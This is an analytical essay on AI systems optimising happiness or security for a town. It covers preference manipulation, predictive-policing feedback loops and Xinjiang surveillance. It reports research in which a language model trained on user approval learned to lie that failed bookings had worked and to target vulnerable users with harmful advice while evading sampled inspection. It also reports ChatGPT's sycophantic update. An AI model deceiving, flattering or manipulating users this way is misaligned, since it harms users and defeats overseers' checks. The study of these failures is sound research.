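People can also become content with very little without any technology. Wants and satisfactions that have shrunk to fit poor circumstances are called adaptive preferences. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discussed them in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from the wants of someone who deliberately trains herself to need less, as the Stoics did, because the fox doesn't notice that his wants are changing. Elster also suggested that an adaptive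 preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns, whereas people don't usually unlearn what they have learned from experience.

The economist Amartya Sen thought satisfaction was a poor basis for judging how deprived people are, because people can adapt to hardship. He often cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although Sen considered widows the more deprived group. The widows may have adapted to poor health, or they may have thought it improper to complain. A better survey would have revealed complaints they were holding back, but adaptation is a harder problem because widows who had adapted were answering honestly.

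Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They seem not to have been angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. They then began to make demands. Their satisfaction may well have fallen at first, and in that case a system that tracked only satisfaction would have recommended cancelling the programme.

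Nussbaum's answer was a list of basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that a government should secure for everyone, even people who are content without them. The risk is that officials will dismiss any preference they dislike as adaptive. The philosopher Uma Narayan has argued that women who go along with restrictive customs are often bargaining, and know what they are giving up and what they get in return. Similarly, a tenant who says she can live with the damp may have adapted to it, or she may just prefer to have the swimming pool.

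### How defenders of happiness reply

A hedonist can point out that people adapt less than these stories suggest. British data show that unemployment and poor health lower life satisfaction considerably, which would be surprising if people got used to everything. A hedonist can also object to contented poverty on hedonistic grounds, because the women without clean water would probably have been even happier with it. A government that maximised happiness would want them to have it, unless spending the same money on something else would produce more happiness.

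The difficult case is a person who has adapted fully and would be no happier with more. The hedonist has to say that this person has lost nothing, which isn't absurd, since plenty of people admire monks who are happy with almost nothing. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that moral feelings distort the usual comparison. A life in the experience machine does nothing for anyone else, and people may mistake this moral fault for something bad for the person living it.

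Those who define welfare as life satisfaction have a different reply. The philosopher L. W. Sumner argued in 1996 that satisfaction counts as welfare only if it is informed and autonomous, meaning roughly that the person knows the relevant facts and that nobody has manipulated her standards. This rules out the machine if she doesn't know she is in it, as well as the app and at least some adaptive preferences. But nobody can tell from a score of 0 to 10 whether a person's satisfaction is informed or autonomous. A council that accepted Sumner's theory would have to check those conditions separately, and could no longer make the satisfaction score its system's only objective.

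### What people would give up happiness for

Most people have had to choose between happiness and something else. In the experiment on pay and sleep that supporters of happiness policy cite, people usually chose what they expected to make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues reported in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012) that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped to explain the exceptions. A system that maximised happiness would therefore tend to choose differently from people when one of these was at stake.

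Another way to find out what people value is to have them choose between different kinds of good. In 2014, Benjamin, Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot had about 4,600 Americans choose between bundles of improvements in their lives. People gave a lot of weight to happiness and life satisfaction, but also to family, health, security, values and freedom. *What Do People Want?*, a later paper by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, uses over a million such choices from 3,358 people to estimate how much a point of each of 126 aspects of wellbeing is worth relative to the others.

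Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, asked people in Britain and the United States (nearly 13,000, according to an earlier version of the paper) to choose between lives with different levels of happiness, income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, people preferred every type of happiness to everything else on the list except health. They also cared more about feeling good than about life satisfaction, but most proposals for happiness policy use life satisfaction, as does the town's objective.

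These results support making happiness a major aim of government, but not the only one. They are also averages, and people disagree. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in the same two countries to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones. People may come to value what they have, or they may have pursued what they already valued. If the first explanation is right, a system that made people happier but less healthy might also make them more likely to approve of the trade-off.

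### From smiling faces to changed minds

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed using machines to make people happy. He suggested training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more powerful machines as their basic values. He developed the idea in a book the following year.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. A machine trained on pictures of happy people smiling could learn to value either the happy people or the smiles, and smiles are much easier to produce in bulk. Hibbard and others replied that a machine that confused happiness with smileys would hardly be intelligent, as Heylighen (2026) reports in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*.

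Current language models can easily explain the difference between a smiley and a happy person. But a machine could understand the difference and still produce smileys if its objective rewarded them, just as students who cram for an exam often know they aren't learning the subject. Even a machine that valued real human happiness could produce it by altering people's brains, so better recognition of happiness solves only part of the problem.

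*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a system can influence the preferences by which people judge it. In one example, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. The first showing is worth −100 to Bob because he dislikes conspiracy theories, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing is worth +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0 and the system runs for three weeks.

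| Week | Left alone | Shown conspiracies, as Bob rates it that week | As the original Bob would rate it | As the final Bob rates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | +100 | −100 | +100 |
| 3 | 0 | +100 | −100 | +100 |
| Total | 0 | +100 | −300 | +300 |

A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him to conspiracies if it looks at least three weeks ahead. A system that uses his final opinion has an even stronger incentive to do so. All the ratings in the table are accurate, and by the third week Bob really does enjoy the conspiracies.

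The system could instead follow Bob's original wish, which was for it to leave him alone. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one, and would pull him back if he ever changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. It can also make people miserable. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A system that served his original ambition would go on encouraging him.

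Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each. Instead of Bob's ratings at the time, at the end or at the start, a system could use the preferences he would have developed without it, but it would then give up on helping him develop better ones. It could follow his ratings at the time but act only in ways that leave his preferences on their natural course, which in many of the examples means doing nothing. It could look only one step ahead, but it might then offer clickbait, which pleases people briefly and loses their trust later. It could follow whichever preferences are correct, but then somebody has to decide which those are.

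The last proposal would allow influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. That seems a reasonable definition of help, and it would permit therapy that a patient welcomed both before and after. But Bob's two selves disagree about everything, so the system could only leave him alone.

The numbers alone can't show whether influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues note that influence that looks bad in one story can look desirable in another with the same mathematical structure. Bob might hate his first piano lesson, for example, and love every lesson after it. To tell piano lessons from conspiracy theories, a system needs information about how a person's preferences changed, which a happiness score doesn't contain.

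### Facebook's ranking change

Social media companies have tried to optimise for something like wellbeing. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show users more posts from friends and family, because research suggested that talking with people they cared about was good for them and passive scrolling was not. He expected users to spend less time on the site. Facebook called the new target "meaningful social interactions".

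Facebook's engineers had to turn this goal into a number. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, a "like" counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five and a substantial comment for thirty. But people also write long comments when they are furious. Company researchers found that misinformation and toxic content were especially common among reshared posts. One Polish political party told Facebook that the change had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from about half.

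The documents suggest that Facebook was also worried about falling engagement, so wellbeing may not have been its only motive. The company denied that its ranking was the source of political division. The case is mostly an example of a poor proxy, since giving a comment thirty points is a poor way to measure happiness. But it also shows how a score can change people who never see it. The party wrote angrier posts because they did better, so its supporters saw angrier posts.

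### Training a chatbot to please people

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn approval from users, who were simulated by other language models. The simulated user's approval or disapproval after each conversation counted as a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model over several rounds to get more thumbs up. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests at the start.

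Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement. In another test, it tried to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it themselves, so the model learned to tell them the booking had worked. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Talking them out of it lowers what they want to match what they can get.

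The most worrying result came from a test in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful advice, while treating nearly everyone else properly. An inspector who sampled a few dozen conversations would probably have found nothing wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't detect a problem either.

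Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

All of this happened in a simulation, and its designers built in the weakness they wanted to study. The vulnerable users' descriptions made it fairly obvious that they were gullible, and Williams and colleagues accept that one of their scenarios, in which users enjoyed taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a system can learn to pick out people it can manipulate, but not how often this would happen with real users.

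OpenAI had a related problem with a real product in April 2025. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

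### What flattery does to people

Flattery can harm users even when they like it. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed quarrels from their own lives, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

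Longer studies are rare. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes one by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those with more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with seeing people in person and more likely to return to the chatbot. The researchers mainly compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, so the study is weaker evidence on whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

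These results resemble Bob's case because the flattering system gets high ratings from people it has changed to some extent. The measured changes are much smaller than becoming a conspiracy theorist, and nobody knows whether they last for years. But if users in the three-week study had rated only the chatbot, its designers would have seen only that people liked it and came back.

### From chatbots to town halls

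None of these systems governed anybody, and there is good reason to expect a government's system to behave differently. A chatbot talks to people and gets thousands of reactions a day, so it can quickly learn which words please them. A system that sets a yearly budget doesn't talk to residents and gets one round of answers a year, so it would have trouble learning to manipulate them by trial and error. It might still manipulate them by planning, if it could predict how they would react.

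The gap gets smaller when governments use chatbots to deliver services. If a council scored a benefits assistant on claimants' satisfaction, the assistant would be in nearly the same position as the booking assistant. When a claim failed, it could raise its score by letting the claimant believe the claim had gone through, or by persuading her that the benefit wasn't worth applying for. The 2% result is relevant here too, because people who depend heavily on public services may be the easiest to mislead and the least likely to complain.

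A government can also change what people want without telling them anything. If the town closed its library and didn't mention it again, residents might miss it less each year, and children who grew up without it might not miss it at all. The satisfaction score would then recover. A system that optimises that score over a long enough period could therefore close services that people would get over losing. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing what a system does with what would have happened if it had done nothing. This definition is difficult to apply to a government, partly because a council that does nothing about a library has still made a decision that shapes what people want.

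OpenAI reversed its update within days because users noticed, objected in public, and could have switched to a competitor. Residents governed by an AI can't leave so easily, and if it had made them content, they might not want to leave or complain.

Some researchers who want AI to promote wellbeing have tried to guard against this. Ruan and colleagues propose detailed measures of human flourishing, but say these are not a ready-made objective for an AI to maximise. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective. They distinguish guidance that people have consented to from goals that others impose on them.

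The council could apply that distinction by telling residents in advance how a programme is meant to change them, and counting the extra happiness only if they agree. Therapy would pass easily, but the app would fail, since few tenants would sign up for something designed to stop them minding the damp. The rule would sometimes be too strict, though. Children can't consent to what school will do to them, and the women in Andhra Pradesh might have turned down a programme if told it would make them angry about their water.

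## What happens when the objective is security?

Suppose the town's council drops life satisfaction and tells its AI system to make residents as secure as possible, because security seems a more objective target than happiness. Whether a burglary happened doesn't depend on the resident's mood, and friendly chat from an app can't undo a theft. The council still has to define security, though, which is harder than it seems.

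### Danger and fear

The political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, described security as the protection of values that people already have. Objectively, it is the absence of threats to those values, and subjectively, the absence of fear that someone will attack them. After the First World War, France asked for extra guarantees against Germany, and other members of the League of Nations suspected that the French were hysterical. French fears look more reasonable now because Germany invaded in 1940.

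Wolfers added that even the objective sense of security isn't fully objective, because nobody can measure the chance of a future attack. The town can count last year's burglaries, but residents want to be safe next year, so the system needs a forecast.

The council also has to choose between reducing danger and reducing fear. If the objective is to reduce danger, the system may do nothing to calm people down, since frightened residents stay indoors at night and are harder to rob. To measure fear, the council would probably ask residents how safe they feel walking alone after dark. The system could then improve the answers by withholding crime figures or sending patrol cars through streets that were already quiet. An objective based on fear therefore has much the same weakness as one based on happiness.

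The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2012), in *Safety and Security*, does not think a government can avoid the problem by ignoring fear. He imagines Americans in 2006 who feared terrorism as much as would have been reasonable in Israel, where attacks were more frequent. Telling them that only rational fears count seems condescending, but calming them might mean harming others, for example if they would feel safe only with every young Muslim man locked up. Waldron also thinks security includes assurance, because someone who gets home unharmed every night, but never knows in advance whether she will, can't plan her life around being safe.

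### Whose safety counts

A town's security score must combine the safety of many people, just as its happiness score combines their satisfaction. Waldron asks why anyone should maximise security without regard to who gets it, and points out that a government can protect some people by endangering others. If police shoot suspected terrorists on sight, people who resemble the suspects may be less safe than before, because they are now in danger from the police.

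Suppose each of the town's 1,000 residents has a 1% chance of suffering serious violence this year. Aggressive policing would halve the risk for 900 of them, but the other 100 live where the police concentrate their raids, and each person's total risk there would rise to 4%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims among the 900 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Expected victims among the 100 | 1 | 4 |
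| Total | 10 | 8.5 |

A system that minimises the total would choose the raids, even though they make the 100 four times as likely to suffer violence. If the score left out police violence, the raids would look even better.

Economists often call security a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and that one person's protection takes nothing from another's. Waldron accepts this for some measures, such as breaking up a terrorist cell that threatens everybody. But it doesn't follow that people are equally safe. His example is poor people in Israel who had to travel by bus when terrorists were attacking buses.

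### Why Hobbes put security first

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for making security the first aim of government. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagined people living without a common power to restrain them. Nobody would farm or build much, because others could take the results, and even peaceful people would have reason to attack first. Hobbes concluded that people should give up most of their natural liberty to a ruler who can protect them. Without security, he wrote, a man who gave up his advantages would "make himself a prey to others" (quoted in Waldron 2006, *Safety and Security*).

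The argument is strong, though limited. People have little use for the town's library if they are afraid to walk there, or for a right to vote if armed men guard the polling station. In *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, Tamar Meisels (2005) draws on this tradition to argue that liberty and safety can't simply be balanced, because liberty requires safety.

However, security can be a prerequisite for other goods without taking unlimited priority over them. Waldron finds it perverse to value security only for the sake of other goods and then spend everything on it. A family that spent its whole income on locks and alarms would have little left to protect. Waldron also notes that people value survival for its own sake, so security isn't merely a means. Even so, a government has reason to provide a good deal of security, but not to maximise it.

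Hobbes wrote in *On the Citizen* that the safety a ruler should protect means as happy a life as possible, not survival in any condition. If the council adopted that definition, its security objective would become something like happiness, with the same measurement problems. Under a narrower definition, it would need some other reason to stop before security crowds out the rest of life.

### An objective with no stopping point

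A security score can nearly always go a little higher, because risk never reaches zero. Suppose a town expects 100 assaults a year, and each new restriction, such as a curfew or compulsory tracking, halves the number that remain but harms residents as much as five assaults would.

| Restrictions | Expected assaults | Harm from restrictions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
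| 4 | 6.3 | 20 | 26.3 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 30 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 50.1 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 100 | 100.0 |

The town does best with four restrictions. A system that minimises only assaults would keep adding more, because each one still improves the score, though by less and less. By the twentieth, residents are about as badly off as they were with no protection at all. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because the score doesn't measure liberty.

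Wolfers similarly argued that a nation must give up something else for each increase in security, and that beyond some point the increase isn't worth the sacrifice. He thought that absolute security was impossible for any country that couldn't dominate the world, and that a country that could would face its dangers at home instead. The number of things to protect can also grow, as when a state acquires a military base to protect its territory and then needs to protect the base.

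Too much effort to increase security can even reduce it. Wolfers described what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma, in which one country's weapons frighten its neighbours into arming, so the first country ends up no safer. Something similar might happen in the town if heavy policing made residents less willing to report crimes or give evidence.

People usually stop well before this point because taxpayers object to the cost and voters dislike curfews. Wolfers observed that countries tend to limit their security efforts to the minimum they consider adequate, which is often less than their generals would like. An AI system with security as its only objective would have no such reason to stop. The council would have to make lost liberty lower the system's score, or set limits that the system can't cross. For Wolfers, choosing the level of security is a moral decision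 because it means deciding what to sacrifice.

### The picture of a balance

Treating lost liberty as a harm suggests the familiar picture of a government balancing liberty against security. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* describes this balance as a needle that moves towards state power in an emergency and towards liberty in quiet times. With this picture, the council can at least see that making the town safer may leave its residents less free.

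In *Security and Liberty*, the law professor Adrian Vermeule (2014) defends a more precise version. He describes a frontier of policies from which a government can't increase either liberty or security without reducing the other. A government not yet on the frontier can improve both. The town might do this by lighting a dark footpath, or by ending police searches that annoy people and find nothing. Vermeule argues that most critics have either shown only that some policies lie below the frontier or redefined liberty as part of security, and that neither refutes the idea.

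He may well be right, but the frontier is of limited use to the council because it doesn't show where the town stands or which point to choose. If it counts only total liberty and total security, it also can't show that one group is losing liberty to protect another. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, finds flaws both in the idea of a trade-off and in the related image of a pair of scales.

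Meisels summarises two worries that Waldron raised in 2003. The first is that most people were giving up other people's liberty rather than their own, because the United States cut the legal protections of foreign residents more than those of citizens after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second is that a state rarely uses new power only for its original purpose. Waldron also wanted proof that a restriction would make people substantially safer, since the need to be seen doing something isn't enough to justify it.

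Concern about unequal sacrifice can also support more policing. Colgate University's *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties* (2022) describes a cartoon in which a wealthy suburbanite denounces a plan for more police powers as a threat to freedom. The people most exposed to violent crime seemed more willing to accept the plan. The suburban critic would gain little from it, so he gave up little by defending freedom. If the 100 residents in the town's poorest streets want more patrols, a council that refuses for the sake of liberty also distributes security unequally.

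Procedures could help the council decide. Sagar, in *Who Holds the Balance*, reports proposals by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for keeping excessive fear out of policy. Officials would weigh costs and benefits using realistic probabilities, elected legislators would have to approve restrictions on liberty, and courts would be especially sceptical of restrictions aimed at particular groups. These procedures assume that officials know roughly where the danger is, which they often learn from police records.

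### Two districts with equal crime

Police forces have used software to forecast where crime will happen, a practice called predictive policing. The software learns from recorded crime, and what police record depends on where they go, so sending them where the software forecasts crime can create a feedback loop.

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. Police record 40% of offences where they patrol and 10% where they don't. District A starts with 11 offences on record and district B with 10, and police patrol whichever district has more on record.

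| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Offences each month | 100 | 100 |
| Records at the start | 11 | 10 |
| New records each month | 40 | 10 |
| Records after a year | 491 | 130 |

After a year, district A seems to have nearly four times as much crime as district B, though both have the same amount and every record describes a real offence. If B had started the first month with one more record than A, B would have looked like the more dangerous district.

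The loop can also hide real differences. If crime in B tripled to 300 offences a month, police would record only 30 of them and keep patrolling A. Offences in B would have to exceed 400 a month before its records began to catch up.

Telling the system to minimise recorded crime would cause the opposite problem. The system would score best by sending out no patrols, because the two districts together record only 20 crimes a month without patrols, compared with 50 when one of them is patrolled.

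### From Oakland to an urn

In 2016, the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac tested the loop with drug offences in Oakland, California. They ran police records through a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting program. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that two parts of the city had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other areas. Public health surveys suggested drug use was much more evenly spread.

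The algorithm's predictions reflected the records. According to an American Mathematical Society summary, the simulated police targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar, and slightly higher among white people. When Lum and Isaac added arrests in the targeted places, the algorithm predicted more and more crime there.

The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that PredPol's makers have said their software doesn't use data on race, which in their view eliminates the possibility of civil rights violations of the kind seen in other systems. But leaving out race doesn't prevent such violations if past policing has already made some neighbourhoods look worse in the data. Other critics objected that drug users' home addresses are a poor guide to where drug crimes happen. In the Human Rights Data Analysis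 Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. They added that the feedback loop doesn't depend on estimates based on home addresses, since the algorithm would make even representative data unrepresentative.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a recorded offence, and its colour shows which of two districts the offence was in. Every day, somebody draws a ball to decide where to send the only officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, somebody adds another ball of the same colour.

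This rule is less extreme than the one in the example above, because the district with fewer records still gets some visits. But it still doesn't reveal how crime is actually split between the districts. If they have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

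Any difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. Suppose police find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. Ensign and colleagues' goal was to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which would give the second district about 52% of them. They proved that its share instead approaches 100%.

Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because people can call the police no matter where the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the Oakland data. The area with the most records had 609, which was 87 times as many as the 7 in a randomly chosen area. Estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high, so the first area should have received 61% of the patrols between the two. When the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered, the first area ended up with all the patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, the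 formula for the urn model puts its share at about 66%. That is a fairly small error, but the formula assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both areas. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm, the loop seemed to persist even with many reports from residents.

### Correcting the records

A council that knew how much crime its police miss could correct the figures directly. In the two-district example, police add 480 records in A and 120 in B over the year. Dividing by the recording rates gives 480 / 0.4 = 1,200 offences in A and 120 / 0.1 = 1,200 in B, which is correct. But if the council believed that police record 20% of offences where they don't patrol, it would estimate 600 in B and still think A had twice as much crime. Surveys of victims can help to estimate these rates for burglary or assault, but they are less useful for drug possession, which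 has no victim to survey.

Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that requires knowing only how patrols are divided between districts. The software should ignore a larger share of what police find in the districts they visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, it keeps a tenth of what officers find in A and nine-tenths of what they find in B. If crime is equal in both districts, the software then adds the same number of records from each on average, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In their simulations, the correction brought the results of both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm close to the true rates, though PredPol's remained noisy.

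The correction relies on discoveries made by police, so every district needs some patrols. It also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search teenagers in one district and ignore them in the other, discarding some of the records won't remove the difference this creates. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail if discoveries and reports don't follow true crime rates.

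### Whether predictive policing works

The best-known evidence in favour comes from George Mohler and colleagues, who published field trials of PredPol's method in 2015. The method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed its forecasts were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime, while patrols that followed the analysts' forecasts had no statistically significant effect. Some of the researchers, including Mohler, had helped found PredPol. Jeffrey Brantingham, another founder, and two colleagues later studied the Los Angeles trial and found that the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when patrols used the algorithm's forecasts and days when they used the analysts'. This comparison is reassuring about the algorithm relative to the analysts, but it can't show whether the analysts were fair.

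Independent trials have been less encouraging. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the RAND Corporation found in 2014 that districts using forecasts had no less property crime than districts using ordinary crime maps. The trial was small, and not all the districts followed the plan. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues reported in 2021 that marked police cars in predicted areas were associated with 31% less property crime than expected, but the result was not statistically significant because the areas were small and had few crimes. Unmarked cars made no clear difference, which suggests that any benefit came from people seeing the police.

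In 2023, The Markup compared 23,631 predictions that PredPol, since renamed Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of the right type in the right place and period, so officers sent to every predicted place would nearly always have found no such crime. The rate was low partly because each prediction covered a small area and a few hours, when any crime is unlikely. Patrols could also have lowered the rate by deterring criminals, but a Plainfield police captain said that his department had seldom, if ever, used the predictions. The comparison doesn't show how well random guesses would have done.

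Forecasts may help police reduce some crimes modestly, but nobody has shown that the effect is large or reliable. The company behind PredPol closed at the end of 2023. An AI system that forecast crime much better would make patrols more efficient, but it would still need a source of records, and someone would still have to decide how far to go in using them.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

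The Chinese government has gone very far in pursuit of security in Xinjiang, a north-western region where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officials used with the region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flagged people for officials to investigate.

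Much of the behaviour the app flagged was legal, such as using unusual amounts of electricity, avoiding the front door or having little to do with neighbours. Officials also treated dozens of ordinary internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. The rules that Human Rights Watch found were mostly simple, such as an instruction to investigate when a car's driver wasn't its registered owner, so the harm didn't depend on a highly capable AI.

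According to a leaked official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government called education and training, and criminally detained another 706. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

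Chinese officials defended their policies in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism, which had killed many people in earlier years. In 2019 they said the region had gone three years without an attack. If that is true, a system that measured only terrorism would record a complete success. Its score would not include the people in the camps or the fear of their families, both of which a broader measure of personal safety would have to count.

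Officials in Xinjiang chose and ran this policy, so the case doesn't show what an AI would do by itself. But the platform made it easier to apply the policy to millions of people. It also left them with few safe ways to object, since avoiding officials and neighbours could itself look suspicious.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has since 2 February 2025 banned the use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement about someone's involvement in a crime if objective and verifiable facts already link that person to it. The ban would cover a system that flagged a man because of his age, address and nationality. A police force might avoid the ban by adding other evidence to the profile, depending on how strictly courts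 read "solely".

The ban applies to predictions about people. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it generally does not cover forecasts about places. The Act also requires developers of "high-risk" systems that continue to learn to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the system's later inputs. But its list of high-risk police systems mostly covers those that assess individuals, so this requirement may not apply to software that only ranks districts, even though it seems designed for such software.

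Even the duties on high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed them, and the first will now start on 2 December 2027. The existing ban remains. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security, a term that Wolfers thought could cover almost any policy.

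### How the two objectives fail

Maximising happiness rewards a system for changing what people want, while maximising security rewards it for restricting what they can do. The restrictions are easier to notice, because residents will probably complain by the twentieth one, whereas residents persuaded to accept damp homes may never complain. But if security is measured by counting assaults, those complaints don't affect the measure, and an official looking for threats may treat them as a reason to watch the people who complain.

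The sources of error also differ. Happiness ratings come from residents, whereas most crime records come from the police, who can distort them just by patrolling some districts and not others. But outsiders can check some of the security data, which is an advantage. Hospitals count stab wounds whether or not the police record them, and murders are hard to hide for long.

The council might combine security and happiness, hoping that each objective would restrain the other. A curfew that everyone hated would lower life satisfaction, giving the system a reason to lift the curfew. But this protects the majority better than it protects minorities. Suppose raids on the town's poorest streets made 900 residents feel safer and raised their life satisfaction by 0.1 points each, while the 100 who lived there lost 0.8 points each. The town would gain 90 points and lose 80, so happiness would rise along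 with security. The system would continue the raids unless the council had given those 100 people a right that neither score could outweigh.

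## What have AI systems done when asked to allocate resources or set policy?

Researchers have let AI systems set taxes, assign work, control the pace of automation and close businesses during an epidemic. Nearly all of this has happened in simulations, where a bad decision harms nobody. Before handing its budget to an AI, the town's council would therefore have to judge whether each system pursued a worthwhile goal and whether the simulated people behaved like real ones.

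### A planner that set taxes

The best-known early experiment is *The AI Economist*, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce published in 2020. In their simulated world, a handful of workers gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses in exchange for coins. The workers differed in skill, and each learned by trial and error to earn as much as possible without working too hard. A separate AI system, the planner, set income tax rates and divided the revenue equally among the workers. It also learned by trial and error, with this objective:

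score = equality × productivity

Productivity was the workers' total income. Equality was calculated from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything.

Because the workers and the planner learned together, the workers could respond to each new tax. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes from one tax year to the next, which lowered their average tax bill. Even so, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher than taxes based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which allows for people working less when taxes rise. But when Zheng and colleagues had people recruited online play a version of the game, the planner's taxes scored only about as well as Saez's.

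The AI Economist's simulated workers had very simple lives. They couldn't emigrate, lobby for an exemption or vote the planner out. According to *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a simulation that is too abstract doesn't reflect how the real world works, while a very detailed one needs more data and knowledge than researchers usually have. The AI Economist is near the abstract end, so its results may offer insight into taxation without showing what rate a government should set.

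The objective is also open to dispute. The planner's score was equality multiplied by productivity, so a tax that raised equality by 25% and cut productivity by 20% would leave the score unchanged (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Some people would gladly accept that trade and others would think it ruinous, but the planner compared policies only by their score.

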